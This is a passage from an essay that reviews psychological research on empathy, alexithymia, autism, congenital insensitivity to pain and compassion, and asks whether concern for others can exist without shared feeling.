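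Bollard thinks that moral agents need reverence for reason, and that affective empathy helps them notice when it applies, since someone who doesn't register another's pain won't ask whether she ought to relieve it. Aaltola (2014), in *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, gives affective empathy an even larger role, as the baseline on which the other parts of moral agency build. Bollard's argument is convincing about human beings who would otherwise overlook people's distress. But an agent that reliably works out who is in pain already has the information that shared feeling would provide, just as a deaf person can learn of a fire from a flashing light instead of an audible alarm.

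Averages for autistic people also hide large differences between them. About half have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, compared with about 5% of other people, according to a 2019 review by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone else received painful stimulation. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had weaker responses in the left anterior insula, a brain area active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. After the researchers allowed for alexithymia, the autistic group responded as strongly as the non-autistic group.

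An invented example shows how alexithymia could make autism look like a lack of affective empathy. Suppose people with alexithymia score 40 on a test of affective empathy and everyone else scores 60, whether or not they are autistic. If half of autistic people have alexithymia, the autistic average is 50. If 5% of non-autistic people have it, the non-autistic average is 59. A researcher who compared only the averages would find a gap of 9 points and might attribute it to autism, even though alexithymia accounts for all of it in this example.

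So Kennett's argument would be better if it were about people with alexithymia. Rebecca Brewer and colleagues (2015) asked people whether it would be acceptable to say various things likely to provoke an emotion in the listener. Among non-autistic people, those with alexithymia judged differently from those without it. Among autistic people, alexithymia made no such difference, and their judgments didn't seem to rely on the listener's likely emotion. This gives Kennett some support, since it suggests that people can reach moral judgments in a way that depends less on feeling.

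Other evidence fits the less encouraging view that concern depends partly on feeling. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2016) gave autistic adults dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Those with more alexithymic traits were more willing to do the harm, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim. But people with alexithymia are unsure what they feel, whereas the non-empathic agent knows exactly how much a burn hurts, so we can't assume that its concern would be weak for the same reason.

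### Misreading in both directions

Researchers who call autistic people poor at cognitive empathy have usually tested how well they understand non-autistic people. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that the failure is mutual, because people who experience the world very differently have trouble understanding each other. He called this the "double empathy problem". Building on this, Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that if non-autistic people have limited empathy for autistic people, and a lack of empathy diminishes moral agency, then non-autistic people too have diminished moral agency when they deal with autistic people.

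In a 2016 study by Rosanna Edey and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic people moved two triangles to act out states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the intended state when an autistic person had moved the triangles, so the failure to understand was partly the viewers' own.

Later tests measured how well people pass on information. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had 72 people pass a story along nine chains of eight. Chains of only autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of only non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost more of it. This was good evidence for Milton's idea, though it came from only three chains of each kind. In 2025 Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people and found no significant difference in how much the three kinds of chain kept. Participants still tended to prefer partners like themselves.

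The larger study is a reason to doubt that mixed groups are generally bad at exchanging information. It is weaker evidence about empathy, because someone can repeat a story accurately without knowing how the teller feels. If Milton is even partly right, though, the agent in the kitchen shouldn't assume its cognitive empathy is equally good with everyone. It may read the stranger correctly and misjudge someone whose face shows hurt differently.

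### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, are born unable to feel physical pain. Like the woman in Kahane's example, they have never felt it. If understanding someone's pain meant replaying a pain of one's own, they shouldn't be able to understand other people's pain.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues asked patients with congenital insensitivity to pain, and people without it, to rate how much pain others were in. The patients gave normal ratings when they heard descriptions of painful events, and they were about as ready as anyone else to infer pain from a face. But when they watched clips of injuries without seeing or hearing the injured person react, their ratings were lower on average and varied more, and the clips upset them less.

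The patients seem to have learned what hurts from other people's words and faces, as a colour-blind person learns that ripe tomatoes are red. Without those cues, they had less evidence of another person's pain. A patient in the kitchen would know the stranger was hurt if he heard her swear, but he might not realize how badly if she burned herself in silence.

Patients who reported more emotional empathy did better, giving higher pain ratings for both faces and injuries. The comparison group showed no such link. One explanation is that people who can feel pain have two guides to someone else's injury, their own past pain and their emotional response to that person, and can manage with the first. The patients have only the second. If so, a non-empathic agent may be able to judge other people's injuries by remembering its own pain. An affectless agent has neither guide and would have to rely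 on what people tell it.

In 2009 Danziger's team scanned 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Many researchers had taken activity in these areas to mean that observers were running their own pain circuits. The patients had no working pain circuits, so the activity must sometimes mean something else. Danziger's team suggested that it reflects how upsetting the scene is, since grief and social exclusion also activate these areas.

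The two groups differed in other ways. More activity in these areas went with more bodily arousal in people who could feel pain, but not in the patients. Only in the patients, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in midline brain areas that help people take another's perspective. Danziger told Science News that for these patients empathy is "far from automatic" (*I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*).

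Other researchers have interpreted the scans more cautiously. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out that the insula and cingulate may respond to anything that stands out, and that a brain that develops without pain may be organized differently. It also reports that dulling people's own pain with hypnosis reduced their brain responses to pain in others, which suggests that the two are connected in most people. *The Anatomy of Suffering* describes people with congenital insensitivity as having blunted responses to others' pain. That description fits the 2006 study's results for the silent clips better than its results for the faces.

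Some people with the condition say they find empathy difficult. *The Stuff of Superheroes* quotes a man called Paul: "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself." He also recalls breaking his own fingers as a child because his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner, so he clearly knew frustration even though he had never felt pain.

Danziger thinks the patients may understand physical pain by relating it to their own emotional pain. The patients therefore show that someone can respond to a kind of suffering he has never had, though he may need to have suffered in some other way. The studies measured how people rated and reacted to pain, but not whether they would try to relieve it.

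### Helping when it is easy to leave

Daniel Batson's experiments with electric shocks measured whether people offered to help. In the first, which Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women each watched a student called Elaine, and half knew they could leave if they refused to take the shocks in her place. Batson also led half the women to believe that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which he expected to increase their concern for her.

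| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed similar (more concern)** | 91% offered | 82% offered |
| **Elaine seemed different (less concern)** | 18% offered | 64% offered |

The women were less willing to help when they could leave, but only if Elaine seemed different from them, so those who felt more concern apparently wanted more than to end their own discomfort. Each group had only 11 women, so 18% is just two people, but May notes that decades of later experiments have supported Batson. In some of them, people who felt concern kept helping even when something else was going to cheer them up.

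Batson called the feeling he was studying "empathy", but he measured it by asking people how sympathetic, tender or compassionate they felt. That is much closer to what this report calls concern than to affective empathy. But the women may also have shared Elaine's distress.

Making Elaine seem similar may also have led Batson's women to see something of themselves in her. Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that this is why people help those close to them. They asked people to imagine someone in need and choose, from pairs of circles that overlapped more or less, the pair that best showed their relationship with that person. They also asked how far people would use the word "we" to describe the relationship. These measures of "oneness" predicted whether people said they would help, and concern didn't predict this independently of oneness. If this explanation is right, the women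 weren't helping Elaine entirely for her own sake.

May gives several reasons to doubt that oneness explains helping. Cialdini's participants only said what they would do in an imaginary case, and they might have chosen the overlapping circles simply to show that they cared. Batson's team ran new experiments to avoid these problems and found no support for this explanation. May's own objection is that people who confused themselves with others would help in strange ways. John would slap his own head if he saw a spider in a man's hair and thought he was looking in a mirror, but he would shout a warning if he knew the man was someone else. The people in these experiments knew who needed help.

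### Feeling with someone and caring about her

Matthew Jordan, Dorsa Amir and Paul Bloom (2016) tried to separate concern from shared feeling. They wrote questions about how readily people catch others' feelings, such as becoming anxious around anxious people, and compared the answers with a standard measure of concern. The answers fell into two distinct groups, so people who catch feelings easily aren't simply the people who care most. Concern predicted generous and cooperative behaviour. When the researchers accounted for concern, catching others' feelings predicted either nothing or slightly less generosity.

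This is the most direct evidence that concern, not shared feeling, leads people to help. But it relies on self-reports, which can be inaccurate, and hardly any of the participants can have been completely unable to share feelings. Concern may require a minimum of affective empathy that nearly everyone has, with anything above that minimum making little difference.

Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues (2014) first trained volunteers to share the feelings of people who were suffering. Afterwards, videos of suffering made the volunteers feel worse than before and produced more activity in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex. The researchers then taught the same people compassion by having them practise extending warm wishes to others. The volunteers' negative feelings fell back, their positive feelings increased, and a different set of brain areas became more active. A comparison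 group that trained its memory showed no such changes.

An earlier study from the same group had found that people helped strangers more in a computer game after a day of compassion training than after memory training. Together, the studies suggest that people can care more about someone while sharing less of her distress. A hospice volunteer may do this when she sits calmly with a frightened patient and wants very much for him to be comfortable. But participants in the later study knew which response each course was meant to produce, and they had learned to share feelings before they learned compassion, so the study couldn't show whether someone who had never shared a feeling could learn to care.

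### The case against empathy

Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that we would be better off relying on what he calls rational compassion. He compares affective empathy to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We feel more for people who are attractive, nearby or like us, and we can't feel a thousand times more for a thousand victims than for one.

In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1995, participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. Of the participants who had tried to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective.

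Jesse Prinz argues that moral judgment doesn't require empathy. People can condemn tax fraud without a particular victim to empathize with, and someone who is robbed doesn't need to imagine the victim's position to know that the robbery was wrong. Prinz also doubts that empathy motivates people very strongly, and thinks that anger at injustice or guilt about one's own behaviour often motivates them more.

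These arguments count against treating shared feeling as the source of all morality, but they don't show that people should do without it. Driver would reply that sentimentalists have always known that feelings need correcting. Hume thought we should judge people from a general point of view that sets aside our own attachments. A woman who realizes she has given money only to charities with appealing photographs can divide it differently next year, but she may still need the feeling to give anything at all. Aaltola adds that people can empathize with an imagined observer of their own conduct. Someone tempted to cheat on his taxes might picture how an honest neighbour would see him, even though he can't picture a victim.

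Concern, Bloom's own remedy, may share the fault. Batson induced and measured the same kind of tender feeling for Sheri as he had for Elaine, so the participants who moved Sheri up the list were probably feeling concern. Concern can favor one child as unfairly as shared distress can. The other children needed someone to take them into account, and an agent that felt nothing might find that easier, provided it cared about any of them at all.

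### Concern with no feeling at all

The experiments give some support to the view that people can care about someone without sharing her feelings at the time. It is less clear that a person who had never shared anyone's feelings would care, because nobody has shown that the participants had never done so. Humans may have to catch other people's feelings as children before they can want others to be well as adults. If so, that is a fact about human development, and an agent that came to care in another way wouldn't have to do the same.

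Nobody has tested whether concern can exist without any feeling. Batson's participants felt tender, Klimecki's felt warm, and Danziger's patients could be upset even though they had never felt a burn. An agent without feelings might want a stranger's injured hand to heal the way it wants to finish a crossword, but no experiment has included anyone who wants things without feeling.
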